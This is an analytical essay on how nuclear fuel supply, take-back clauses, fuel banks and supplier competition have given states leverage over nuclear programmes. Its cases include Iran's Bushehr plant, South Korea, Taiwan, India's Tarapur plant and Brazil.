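Rumyantsev and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed the fuel agreement on 27 February 2005, during a visit to the plant. Russia would supply fuel on condition that Iran returned it after use. Tehran had at first rejected this condition, according to DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal* (2005). Its change of mind is some evidence that the fuel gave Russia leverage, since Iran had paid for a reactor that was useless without the fuel. But the agreement took more than two years to sign, and the two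 governments kept the cost and timing of the returns secret.

The first fuel for Iran's Bushehr plant was ready by April 2005, but Russia did not begin delivering it until 16 December 2007 and finished on 28 January 2008. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran* (2008) attributes the delay to both the controversy and slow construction, so it is hard to say how much of it was deliberate pressure. If Moscow hoped the delay would stop Iran's own enrichment, it failed. Iran refused to suspend enrichment after the UN Security Council ordered it to in December 2006, and Russia delivered the fuel anyway.

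The wait hurt Russia's standing with Iran. When engineers had to unload the fuel again in early 2011, Iranian officials called Russia an "unreliable partner", and state media blamed politics for the delays (The Moscow Times, 2011). The reactor joined the grid later that year.

Very little of the used fuel, and possibly none, seems to have gone back to Russia. In 2026 the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, said that Bushehr held 210 tonnes of used fuel and 72 tonnes of other fuel. Gorchakov (2026), a nuclear analyst at Bellona, calculates that such a reactor would have discharged roughly 210 tonnes since 2011, and concludes that the fuel has accumulated in Iran.

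Sokolski's heat figure also suggests that Iran had sent little fuel back. Dividing it by 210 tonnes gives about 37,000 megawatt-days per tonne, already on the low side for this type of reactor. If Iran had returned a lot of fuel, the reactor would have used more fuel to produce the same heat, and the average would be lower still. This doesn't prove that either side broke the agreement, since the schedule is secret. But after more than 14 years of operation, a condition Washington had spent years pressing for had not produced its intended result.

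The war of 2026 made the stock more worrying. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and projectiles struck the plant's grounds at least three times in March, although Iran and Rosatom reported no damage to the plant itself. Rosatom had more than 600 people there in early March and withdrew all but a few dozen volunteers over the following weeks, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). Rosatom said the reactor was still running, but Sokolski's *Blocking Iran's Other Option* (2026) described it in April as being in cold shutdown.

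During the ceasefire that followed, Russian staff began returning in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). Sputnik's *Rosatom Returns 135 Personnel to Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant in Iran* (2026) reported that 135 were back by 11 October. Most were there to build two more reactors, and the first was due for planned maintenance. Iran owns and operates the first reactor, and Rosatom has promised to keep supplying its fuel and spare parts.

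Experts disagree about how dangerous the used fuel is. Sokolski argues that Iran could make its first plutonium bomb as quickly as a uranium one, and he wants near-real-time cameras at the plant and regular removal of the fuel. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi thinks Sokolski overstates the risk, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* (2026). Gorchakov considers a bomb made from the used fuel highly unlikely, because plutonium from a power reactor is less suitable for weapons and Iran would need a complex facility to separate it.

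Plutonium that is less suitable for weapons can still be used in them. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, and the IAEA uses the same 8-kilogram threshold for nearly all plutonium. The dispute is about whether Iran could build a small separation plant without anyone noticing in time to stop it. That question would matter much less if the fuel were shipped out of the country.

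### What take-back could not reach

The return clause dealt with plutonium from Bushehr, but Iran's most direct route to a bomb was uranium enrichment, which it developed elsewhere. In August 2002, while Russia was still trying to get the clause signed, an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz. Digges (2005) wrote that the return of the fuel had become "somewhat academic" once Iran could expect to enrich uranium itself.

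By 2026 Iran had slightly more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and nobody outside Iran was sure where it was. It contains about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten of the IAEA's 25-kilogram significant quantities. The used fuel at Bushehr holds about 25 times as many significant quantities, but governments worry much more about the enriched uranium because it needs only a little further enrichment.

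Russia had supplied neither the uranium nor the centrifuges, so it had no contractual claim to this material and could only offer to take it. In April 2026 the Kremlin said that its offer was not being negotiated and that Washington had no interest in it (Garvey, 2026, *Russia Says It Can Take Iran's Enriched Uranium. Will That Happen?*). Iran had sent Russia more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in December 2015, but it did so under a nuclear agreement with six powers that lifted sanctions. That agreement was a much larger bargain than the Bushehr contract, which could not have secured the transfer.

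Russia could in principle have threatened to stop fuelling Bushehr unless Iran gave up enrichment. Chuen doubted in 2003 that this would be enough, because Tehran did not want its programme to depend on foreign fuel and its own fuel plants were well under way. Bushehr was also a small part of Iran's electricity supply, so losing it would have been expensive but bearable. The threat could not have persuaded Iran's leaders to give up enrichment, which they saw as a matter of sovereignty and security.

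Russia also had a lot to lose by withdrawing from Bushehr: payments under the contract, the chance to build more reactors, and conventional arms sales. Ukraine had cancelled a contract to supply turbines for the plant at American urging, and later complained that the promised compensation had brought neither investment nor jobs. Russia could see from this that a supplier might get little in return for withdrawing.

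The sale did weaken Iran's public case for enrichment. A country with one power reactor and a contract for its fuel has no obvious commercial need for a large enrichment plant, and a return clause makes reprocessing harder to justify. The National Academies study argues more generally that a country that turns down a good offer of fuel guarantees will face more suspicion about its motives. That suspicion can help a supplier assemble a coalition for sanctions, but it doesn't stop enrichment.

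### Fuel banks and guarantees

Iran had its own reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it bought into Eurodif, a multinational enrichment company with a plant in France, but its share did not give it access to the plant's services. Other countries worry that a supplier might cut them off for political reasons, and such fears can justify a national enrichment plant. Since the mid-2000s, governments and the IAEA have tried to address these fears by guaranteeing supply.

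The Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which opened in December 2010, holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for two full loads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. If a country loses its supply for non-commercial reasons, the IAEA's director general can ask Russia to release some. The buyer pays the market price. To qualify, a country must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities and no unresolved safeguards issue before the agency's board, according to Harvey's *From Theory to Reality*.

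That same month, the board approved a second reserve, which the IAEA itself would own. Governments promised about $100 million, and the investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The reserve is about half the size of the Russian one, and the IAEA later placed it in Kazakhstan.

Britain proposed an enrichment bond, which requires no stored uranium. Under the bond, which the IAEA board approved in March 2011, a supplier government promises in advance not to stop its companies from enriching uranium for the buyer. If the director general certifies that the buyer has met its nonproliferation obligations, the supplier must issue the export licence. No court can punish a supplier that refuses, but everyone would see that it had acted for political reasons.

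The bond resembles the supplier's binding promise in Clayton and colleagues' model. A supplier that signs gives up the ability to threaten a cutoff over human rights, trade or a vote at the United Nations, and can threaten one only over a breach of the buyer's nuclear commitments.

Few countries have given up the right to enrich in exchange for such guarantees, partly because the guarantees do not require it. Six supplier countries proposed in 2006 that only states without enrichment should qualify. Many developing countries saw this as a first step towards taking away their rights, and in 2010 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 countries, rejected attempts to discourage "sensitive" peaceful activities. Its members held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA board. The board therefore approved the reserves only in a form open to any country with ordinary safeguards. The final version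 of Britain's bond did not even require the Additional Protocol, which Britain had wanted as a condition.

Buyers also had little need for insurance against a supply cutoff. No country with comprehensive safeguards had ever had to shut down a power reactor because a supplier refused to ship fuel, according to *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management*. A worried operator can stockpile an extra year's fuel for one large reactor for $30 million to $60 million, based on the price of $1,500 to $3,000 a kilogram given by the National Academies. South Korea already had about a year's supply.

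The reserves are also limited technically because they hold uranium hexafluoride, which a factory still has to turn into fuel assemblies that fit a particular reactor. A country that depends on one foreign company for its assemblies would still lack a supplier if that company stopped work, however much uranium the IAEA released.

Russia tried a more exclusive arrangement with its International Uranium Enrichment Center, also at Angarsk. Only countries without their own enrichment can buy from it. Shareholders get preferential supply and a share of the profits, but no access to the technology. Kazakhstan and Ukraine each took 10 percent, and Ukraine bought its share a few years before Russia seized Crimea. *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management* warns that a small shareholder in such a centre becomes almost wholly dependent on one supplier, and compares joining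 to a marriage that would be difficult and costly to end.

The National Academies thought that taking back spent fuel would probably be a stronger inducement than any of these guarantees, because it solves a problem buyers actually have. They also suggested that a country could promise not to enrich for 10 or 20 years and in return get protection against every kind of interruption, including commercial failures and perhaps extreme price rises. A government might find that easier to accept than permanently giving up the right to enrich. Neither of the fuel reserves the IAEA approved in 2010 offers such a trade.

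## What threats to withhold nuclear supply achieved

The United States pressed its nuclear customers hardest in the years after India's 1974 nuclear test. It told South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing, and both gave way. It also tried to make India accept inspections at plants unconnected to American supplies, but India refused. Because South Korea and Taiwan relied on American military protection as well, it is hard to say how much the threat of losing reactors and fuel influenced their decisions.

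### South Korea's French plant

President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. According to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), the Nixon administration had decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and Park doubted that the United States would defend the country in a crisis. In April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French company for a small reprocessing plant. American officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

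South Korea was building its first power reactor, Kori-1, with American help, and wanted to buy a second, Kori-2. Washington could withhold the export licence for a shipment of fuel to Kori-1, due in August 1975, and $249 million in finance for Kori-2 from the Export-Import Bank, a US government bank that helps foreigners buy American goods. The French company had spent only about $4 million on the reprocessing project, and French officials said they would not object to a cancellation if someone repaid the company.

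The fuel licence probably won the United States a concession. That June, American officials asked South Korea to confirm that the United States could veto reprocessing of used fuel from American reactors. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* (Habib, Vest and Lord, 1975) shows that officials planned to recommend the licence once they had this agreement. South Korea soon agreed. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor of its own, insisted on a similar veto. The French plant would then have needed permission to reprocess fuel from either country's reactors. But Park could break these promises once the plant was built, so American officials wanted to stop its construction.

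The administration used the loan to press Seoul to give up the plant. The House banking subcommittee had warned the Export-Import Bank that it would probably oppose the financing unless Seoul did so, and the Senate committee had similar concerns. Their opposition made the threat more believable, because the administration could not simply change its mind and provide the money. Ambassador Richard Sneider delivered the message in August.

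On 8 September and again on 23 October, Seoul refused to cancel the plant. Korean officials said the plant was for study, that cancelling would damage their credibility with France, and that Japan was getting a much larger French plant without American objections. Sneider reported that the comparison with Japan caused real resentment. But in Washington, the Korean ambassador conceded that cancellation "might be necessary" if the Americans insisted.

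Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing and thought Seoul suspected the same of Washington. The Koreans also seemed convinced they could easily find other suppliers. French companies were already discussing the sale of two reactors, which might have replaced later American orders and perhaps even Kori-2. The loan was large, but South Korea might have been able to borrow elsewhere.

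### Why Seoul gave way

On 2 December Secretary of State Henry Kissinger approved a tougher plan, drawn up by Habib and Lord. Sneider would say that the administration was going to withdraw its request for the loan and that future nuclear cooperation between the governments could suffer. The plan ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship, but Sneider was to stress how much the cancellation mattered to relations as a whole.

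That distinction was hard to maintain with a country that needed American troops to deter North Korea. Earlier in the year, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* had criticised the State Department for assuming that it could keep the defence relationship out of the dispute. In December, according to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* (2001), Ambassador Sneider asked whether South Korea was prepared to jeopardise its partnership with the United States in political and security matters as well as nuclear ones.

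Cleary also writes that American officials threatened to withdraw their troops. The November plan shows that this was not the policy at that stage, though officials may have made the threat later. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* also describes American threats to break off the alliance, especially after 1975.

South Korea was losing its French supplier at the same time. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missile technology and advanced computers, and did not want to fight Washington over a small plant. But cancelling a signed contract would have angered the Gaullists in the French government, who favoured nuclear exports, so he asked President Ford to get the Koreans to cancel it and withheld his approval in the meantime. The French company told a Korean official about this in mid-December, according to Choi and Lee (2024) in *The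 Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*. Canada was also delaying the nuclear cooperation agreement that South Korea needed for its Canadian reactor.

Seoul was still bargaining in mid-January, although Cleary dates the cancellation to December. *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) records Deputy Prime Minister Nam telling Sneider on 14 January that the government had come a long way towards reversing its position. Nam asked for more time and more than one round of talks, but Sneider replied that one round should be enough. Seoul also still wanted assurances of American help. South Korea cancelled later that month.

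Threatening the loan alone had not worked, since Seoul refused twice knowing the money was at risk. By January it also had reason to worry about the alliance and no longer expected France to deliver. Choi and Lee give most weight to France's change of mind, while Cleary credits the whole economic and military relationship more than the diplomats' efforts. The two developments came within a few weeks of each other, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

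On either account, the threat to withhold nuclear finance was secondary. Washington's most effective nuclear diplomacy may have been in Paris, where it closed off South Korea's alternative source of supply. It did so partly by offering France military technology, a large concession for stopping a $4 million project.

Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But Park was still interested in weapons after the contract ended. Lodal and Elliott had predicted this, because cancelling it would not address the fears that made him want a bomb. The Carter administration later let South Korea acquire a laboratory for examining used fuel, where scientists could practise some of the same techniques, and objected only to its size.

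### Taiwan and its research reactor

Taiwan's government had similar fears. Washington was improving relations with Beijing, and Taipei did not know how long it could count on American support. Canada had sold Taiwan the same type of research reactor that made the plutonium for India's test. In a 1972 estimate, American intelligence analysts concluded that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year and that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb. They doubted that it would go ahead with a test, partly because it might then lose American protection.

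Taiwan would still have needed a reprocessing plant, and it repeatedly tried to get one. In 1973 it approached Belgian and French companies. A visiting American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Taiwan's foreign minister said it had "definitely dropped" the idea. In 1976 American officials found a secret programme to acquire the technology. That September, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop, but a few months later the government's nuclear research institute was talking to a Dutch firm about reprocessing (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*).

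In March 1977 American officials learned that the research reactor's fuel pond had an exit port that IAEA safeguards did not cover. Operators could have used it to remove fuel rods unseen, although nobody had found any missing. The Carter administration decided that promises were not enough and demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over all its plutonium to the United States and end any work that could produce weapons material. Taiwan also had to place all present and future nuclear facilities under the safeguards in its agreement with the United States. The State Department drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

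Chiang accepted in April. Taiwan ended its dealings with the Dutch firm, closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium and shut down the reactor, telling most of the institute's staff that the shutdown was for routine maintenance. The United States later let the reactor restart under stricter conditions and offered to supply low-enriched fuel if Taiwan converted the reactor to use it, as a cable in the National Archives shows. But in the summer of 1978 American inspectors found signs of secret enrichment work, and Washington made further demands of Chiang.

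Taiwan's nuclear power programme gave the United States leverage. Taiwan was building American power reactors, but the existing agreement limited how much fuel the United States could supply, so Taiwan needed a new one. By December 1978 American officials had drafted a confidential assurance to go with the new agreement, in which Taiwan would confirm the secret promises it had made since 1976.

American officials also used nuclear trade to help people in Taipei who wanted to comply. In 1977, when the atomic energy official Victor Cheng was about to visit Washington to discuss the licence for the first power reactor, Ambassador Leonard Unger recommended giving him every consideration. The United States also set conditions on sales by other countries. When West German firms wanted to work on Taiwanese reactors in 1980, American officials told the West German government that Taiwan's promises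 to the United States would have to cover the German equipment too.

Chiang thought Taiwan complied mainly because it needed American protection. In September 1978 he complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and said it could do so because of the island's vulnerability and its "unique relationship" with the United States. No other country would have replaced that protection. Without it, the government might have lost the island, a much more serious risk than the expense of a reactor fuel shortage.

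The military threat could backfire, because an ally that fears abandonment has more reason to obey but also more reason to want a bomb. Unger warned in 1977 that the coming break in diplomatic relations would probably affect Taiwan's nuclear decisions. Washington broke relations at the start of 1979, and within days a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium that the country needed nuclear weapons. A threat to withhold fuel carries less of this risk, because a power cut does not make a government feel that it needs a deterrent.

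The defence treaty expired at the end of 1979, so the next dispute showed how much influence the United States had without a formal alliance. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute, disappeared with his family while on holiday. Chang had been working for the CIA, which took the family to the United States. American officials then inspected the institute and found that it had broken the earlier understandings by building a new hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut the research reactor, permanently this time, and President Lee Teng-hui had to sign another promise.

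By then six American-designed power reactors were producing about half of Taiwan's electricity, so a fuel cutoff would have done far more damage than in 1977. But Taiwan also still bought most of its weapons from the United States, and it is not clear whether American officials threatened to withhold fuel or weapons. In 2007 Burr was waiting for the government to release records of the episode. The pressure depended on good intelligence. Taiwan had broken its promises several times, and without inspectors and informants Washington would not have known when to make a threat.

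### India and the fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, with two American reactors and a loan of about $80 million. It promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years, and India promised to use only American fuel in the plant and to accept safeguards there. This appeared to give the United States strong leverage, because India couldn't enrich uranium itself and had agreed not to buy it elsewhere.

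The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur, and the United States kept sending fuel to the power station. The dispute over fuel began with the 1978 US law that required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and it said the United States had no right to add a condition to a contract 15 years after signing it.

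Indian officials countered that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer be bound by its obligations under the agreement, including the safeguards at Tarapur and the American veto over reprocessing. A cutoff meant to put more of India's nuclear programme under inspection could therefore have left less of it under inspection, and given India a new source of plutonium in the used fuel that had accumulated at the plant over the years.

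President Carter had signed the 1978 law but did not want to carry out the threat. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against licences for two more shipments, totalling about 38 tons. Carter overruled it in June, as he wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Congress could block the exports only if both houses agreed. In September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop them, but the Senate backed Carter by 48 to 46.

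Congress had tried to make the cutoff automatic, and the president waived it at almost the first opportunity. India would have learned that Washington could give way, but also that the next shipment might depend on two or three senators. Neither government wanted this to continue, and in July 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel. India would keep the safeguards at Tarapur, and France did not require them anywhere else.

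Washington had in effect helped its customer find another supplier. The arrangement kept inspectors at the power station and ended an obligation that the United States found embarrassing, but it also removed most of Washington's remaining leverage. After the French arrangement ended in 1993, China and later Russia supplied the fuel. India never accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. It tested more weapons in 1998, and in 2008 Washington persuaded the other nuclear suppliers to exempt it from the rule requiring such safeguards.

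The Tarapur case suggests that a fuel contract gives a supplier little influence over a programme the buyer considers vital to its security. The station produced only a small part of India's electricity, and the United States had no troops there to withdraw. Accepting full safeguards would have meant opening India's weapons work to inspectors, so the United States was asking for far more than it could take away.

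### Threats that never had to be made

These disputes may understate how well threats work, because successful threats are easy to miss, as Drezner argued about economic coercion in general. Nicholas Miller applied the point to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), arguing that a government may never start a weapons programme if it expects sanctions to work against it.

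An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 15 of them depend so heavily on the United States that they would give in to sanctions. If none of them expects sanctions, all 20 start programmes and sanctions stop 15, so the success rate is 75 percent. If all of them expect sanctions, the 15 dependent governments never start. The other five start anyway and ignore the sanctions, so the success rate is zero. In both cases, the policy keeps the same 15 governments from getting a bomb.

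Miller argued that something like this happened in the late 1970s. Congress passed laws in 1976, 1977 and 1978 that threatened to cut off aid or nuclear exports to countries that broke certain rules. Before then, a government could reasonably hope that Washington would overlook a weapons programme, as Park hoped it would after Israel's example. Miller tested the idea with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

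As the argument predicts, countries that depended on the United States for trade or security became less likely to start weapons programmes after the late 1970s. The governments that still started them were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. South Korea and Taiwan also fit the argument, since both had started before the threat became credible. They had misjudged the risk, and they depended on the United States enough to back down when they realised this.

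The effect of the threats is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start. Many dependent countries may never have wanted a bomb, especially if an alliance made them feel safe. The threats also coincided with more countries joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with the main suppliers agreeing to be more careful about selling reprocessing and enrichment plants. Miller's evidence makes it likely that sanctions achieved more than the visible cases suggest, but it doesn't show exactly how much.

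It also reflects general dependence on the United States more than dependence on American reactors and fuel. A government considering a weapons programme in 1985 had to weigh the risk to its exports, loans and perhaps its defence. It is hard to find a government that gave up a weapons programme mainly because it feared losing its uranium supply.

### Offers made before the sale

A supplier can also set conditions before it sells anything. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that nuclear trade did most for nonproliferation in this way. After 1974 most major suppliers made their help conditional on the buyer joining nonproliferation agreements, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In case studies of how individual governments decided whether to join, Gibbons found that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them. Once they were members, they had more to lose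 if they later decided to build weapons.

South Korea shows both the strength and the limits of threats to withhold nuclear supply. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but its intelligence service and defence ministry opposed ratification. It ratified the treaty in 1975, largely because Canada made this a condition of selling it a reactor. President Park was pursuing a bomb at the time and did not stop. But the treaty brought in IAEA inspectors, and Park would have had to renounce it openly before building a weapon.

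Egypt also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but it delayed ratification because Israel stayed outside the treaty. It ratified in 1981, when it was trying to buy reactors from the United States, France and West Germany. It never built those reactors, and construction of its first nuclear power plant, supplied by Russia, began only in 2022. Egypt has remained in the treaty, so the prospect of sales gained the suppliers a lasting commitment even though the sales never took place.

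Case studies like these can show that an offer mattered to particular governments, but not how often it did. Some countries would have joined anyway, and a few joined and then cheated. More broadly, Corey Hinderstein challenges the common belief that nuclear cooperation gives a supplier influence over a country's decisions about weapons, in Squassoni's collection *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021).

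Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, argues that the United States can no longer rely on denying technology to its allies, because France, Russia and eventually China can sell it to them, and that it is reluctant to punish allies over programmes that are legal under the treaty. Volpe recommends offering them substantial political, economic and military help in return for giving up enrichment and reprocessing. The paper's main concern is timing, because such offers are likely to work only at the earliest stage, when a government has only a plan to give up. Once it has built a plant, it would have to give that up and face the scientists and companies that depend on it.

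American talks with Iran in the 1970s offer some support. The Shah planned a huge nuclear programme, including six to eight American reactors, but had no reprocessing plant. Iran rejected an American veto over reprocessing in 1975, and in 1976 it turned down an offer that would have let the United States buy back the used fuel. By August 1978, after Carter and Congress took a harder line, Iran's negotiators had accepted the veto and agreed not to reprocess American fuel in Iran, as Cleary describes. The revolution came before anyone signed the agreement, so no one can know whether Iran would have kept to it.

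Volpe thought inducements could work with Saudi Arabia or Jordan but probably not with Japan or South Korea, whose programmes were too advanced. Later events involving South Korea fit this view. In November 2025 Washington said it would support South Korean enrichment and reprocessing, within the limits of the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. Kissinger had approved the campaign against the French plant half a century earlier.

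The Saudi agreement of July 2026 gives less support to Volpe's argument. Saudi Arabia had no enrichment plant to give up, and the United States could offer it reactors, weapons and a closer security relationship. Even so, the United States did not get a Saudi promise not to enrich uranium.

Volpe also recognises that rewarding governments for giving up sensitive technology encourages others to show an interest in it. Choi and Lee think that in 1975 Park's government in South Korea kept the French contract alive partly to see what Washington would offer for its cancellation.

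## How rival nuclear suppliers weakened American leverage

In the 1960s almost every utility outside the Soviet bloc that needed enriched uranium depended on the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had three enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, which the government had built for its weapons programme. They could produce far more than the military needed, so the AEC could sell the surplus cheaply. As late as 1974 it charged $42.10 per unit of enrichment work. A large reactor needed about 100,000 units a year, which cost about $4.2 million.

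*Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, a 1986 law article, points out that the American government, as the only seller, could set whatever prices and conditions it liked. According to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, the government kept enrichment technology secret partly to prevent the spread of weapons and partly because a country with its own plant would no longer need American fuel.

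France tried to escape this dependence from the start. In late 1954 it began talks with Britain about building an enrichment plant, but the talks collapsed after the United States objected, citing a wartime agreement. France then proposed a joint plant to its European partners, who lost interest when the United States offered them plentiful cheap fuel. That fuel delayed a commercial rival for more than a decade, but France also wanted uranium for bombs, and in 1960 it began building a plant alone at Pierrelatte to make it.

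### What Europe decided before 1974

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges since the 1950s. In 1960 the AEC asked them to classify the work, which did not require them to stop it. At the end of 1968 the three governments announced that they would develop the technology together, and in 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which set up the enrichment company Urenco. They wanted a supply of enriched uranium that did not depend on the United States, and the business looked profitable. Each government got a veto over sensitive decisions, such as where to build plants and whether to share the technology.

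France preferred gaseous diffusion, the older method it used at Pierrelatte, which pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Diffusion plants are economical only when very large, so France needed partners who would invest and promise to buy. It formed a study group that in 1973 became the company Eurodif, with Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden as partners. That March, *International contracts on uranium enrichment* (1973), a paper by the French atomic energy commission, argued that the American AEC's position as sole supplier gave its contracts a strong political character and that users should develop an alternative.

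The Soviet Union had also agreed to enrich uranium for France. Washington offered to help build a multinational plant in Europe, using American technology, only after that agreement, when the European projects were well advanced. SIPRI reports that the Europeans were sceptical and that disagreements within the American government eventually ended the offer.

These decisions all came before the United States stopped taking orders in the summer of 1974, so the halt can't have caused them. American policy may still have helped Eurodif in its last stages. In May 1973 the AEC announced that customers would have to sign contracts eight years before first delivery and commit to at least ten years of supply. Until then it had required only about a year's notice. By March 1974 European utilities showed little interest in signing, partly because they wanted to stay free to buy from Urenco or Eurodif.

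### The closed order book

The utilities changed their minds just before the AEC's deadline of 30 June 1974. At the end of May, AEC officials in Brussels expected Western European requests for only seven reactors, but a month later they had requests for 33. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, could not fully explain the rush. The 1973 oil crisis had led governments to plan more reactors. Europe was building its own enrichment plants, but Urenco was running about two years late and France's share of Eurodif's output would no longer cover its needs.

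The AEC's signed and pending contracts covered reactors with a total capacity of 364,000 megawatts, but its plants could fuel about 320,000 at most. On 9 June the agency suspended new long-term contracts, except for those with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. Other customers could see that a political promise mattered more than their place in the queue.

On 6 August the AEC agreed to sign contracts for all 15 pending American requests and 33 foreign ones. It offered the other 45 foreign customers contracts that would take effect only if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Using plutonium this way would reduce the demand for enrichment. Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers even without that approval, but he resigned three days later. The AEC also said it would take no more long-term orders. It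 expected private companies to meet later demand, but none had committed to building a plant.

GAO warned that the uncertainty might encourage foreign suppliers and deprive the United States of the influence of a dominant seller, including over the spread of nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* similarly said that delay and uncertainty were increasingly driving customers to look elsewhere or start their own enrichment programmes.

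The evidence of damage is clearer for the 1978 law that imposed new conditions on existing customers. In early 1979 Euratom, the European nuclear community, ended American enrichment contracts for three West German reactors, according to a paper from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. That made eight foreign cancellations since June 1978. Euratom cited security of supply and doubts about when export licences would arrive. The Energy Department was surprised, because it thought no other supplier matched the American terms. If it was right, these customers accepted worse terms to get a supply they trusted more.

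They could do so because plenty of enrichment was now for sale. The Christian Science Monitor's *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel* (1981) put world capacity at twice demand. Utilities had cancelled or delayed many of the reactors planned after the oil crisis, and European governments needed orders for their new plants. Eurodif's plant alone could eventually produce 10.8 million units of enrichment work a year, according to the European Commission (2004). By the AEC's figure, that is enough for about 108 large reactors.

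### The sale to Brazil

Brazil was one of the countries waiting for American fuel contracts when the AEC suspended them. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell it eight reactors and plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing. American companies could compete to sell the reactors, but their government would not let them offer enrichment or reprocessing plants. The fuel shortage gave Brazil a reason to want its own enrichment, though it had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and may have wanted the technology anyway.

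Washington pressed West Germany to withhold the sensitive plants, and then pressed Brazil, but neither gave way. Brazil had no American troops defending its border, and West Germany stood to lose a very large order. Deliveries later slowed, but mainly because Brazil's nuclear programme had slowed.

An invented example shows why sellers make such offers even when they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose two suppliers have equal chances of winning an order worth 100, so each can expect 50. If only one offers to include an enrichment plant, it is sure to win, but a sale that includes the plant harms each supplier by 30 because the buyer might build a bomb. If the rival holds back, offering the plant brings 70 instead of 50. If the rival offers it, offering it too brings 20 instead of a loss of 30. Each supplier therefore does better by offering the plant, whatever the other does, and both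 end up with 20 instead of the 50 each could have expected if both had held back.

The suppliers responded by agreeing on common rules. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington and Moscow wanted strict limits on enrichment and reprocessing exports, while France, West Germany and Japan resisted. By 1976 the group had 15 members and a set of voluntary guidelines, which it published in 1978.

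The group could not undo the Brazilian contract, but France agreed in 1976 to stop exporting reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977. Both exempted contracts they had already signed. The United States required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities from 1978, but the group did so only after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. Until then, a buyer that refused these safeguards could go to another member, as India did when France took over the supply of fuel to Tarapur.

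### What buyers gain from competition

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers largely explains how easily countries can get what they need for a bomb. A buyer with several sellers to choose from can get a lower price, better technology and weaker conditions. It doesn't even need to hold an auction, because each seller knows it has competitors.

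A requirement to return used fuel is worth little if the buyer can get a reactor elsewhere without it. Romania exploited this well. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a power reactor on condition that it import Soviet fuel and return the used fuel. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb, so the government negotiated with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany instead. It eventually agreed to buy five Canadian reactors, on terms so generous that the head of Canada's state nuclear company had asked, "Are we that desperate?" The Canadian reactors were of a type that makes more plutonium than the Soviet one.

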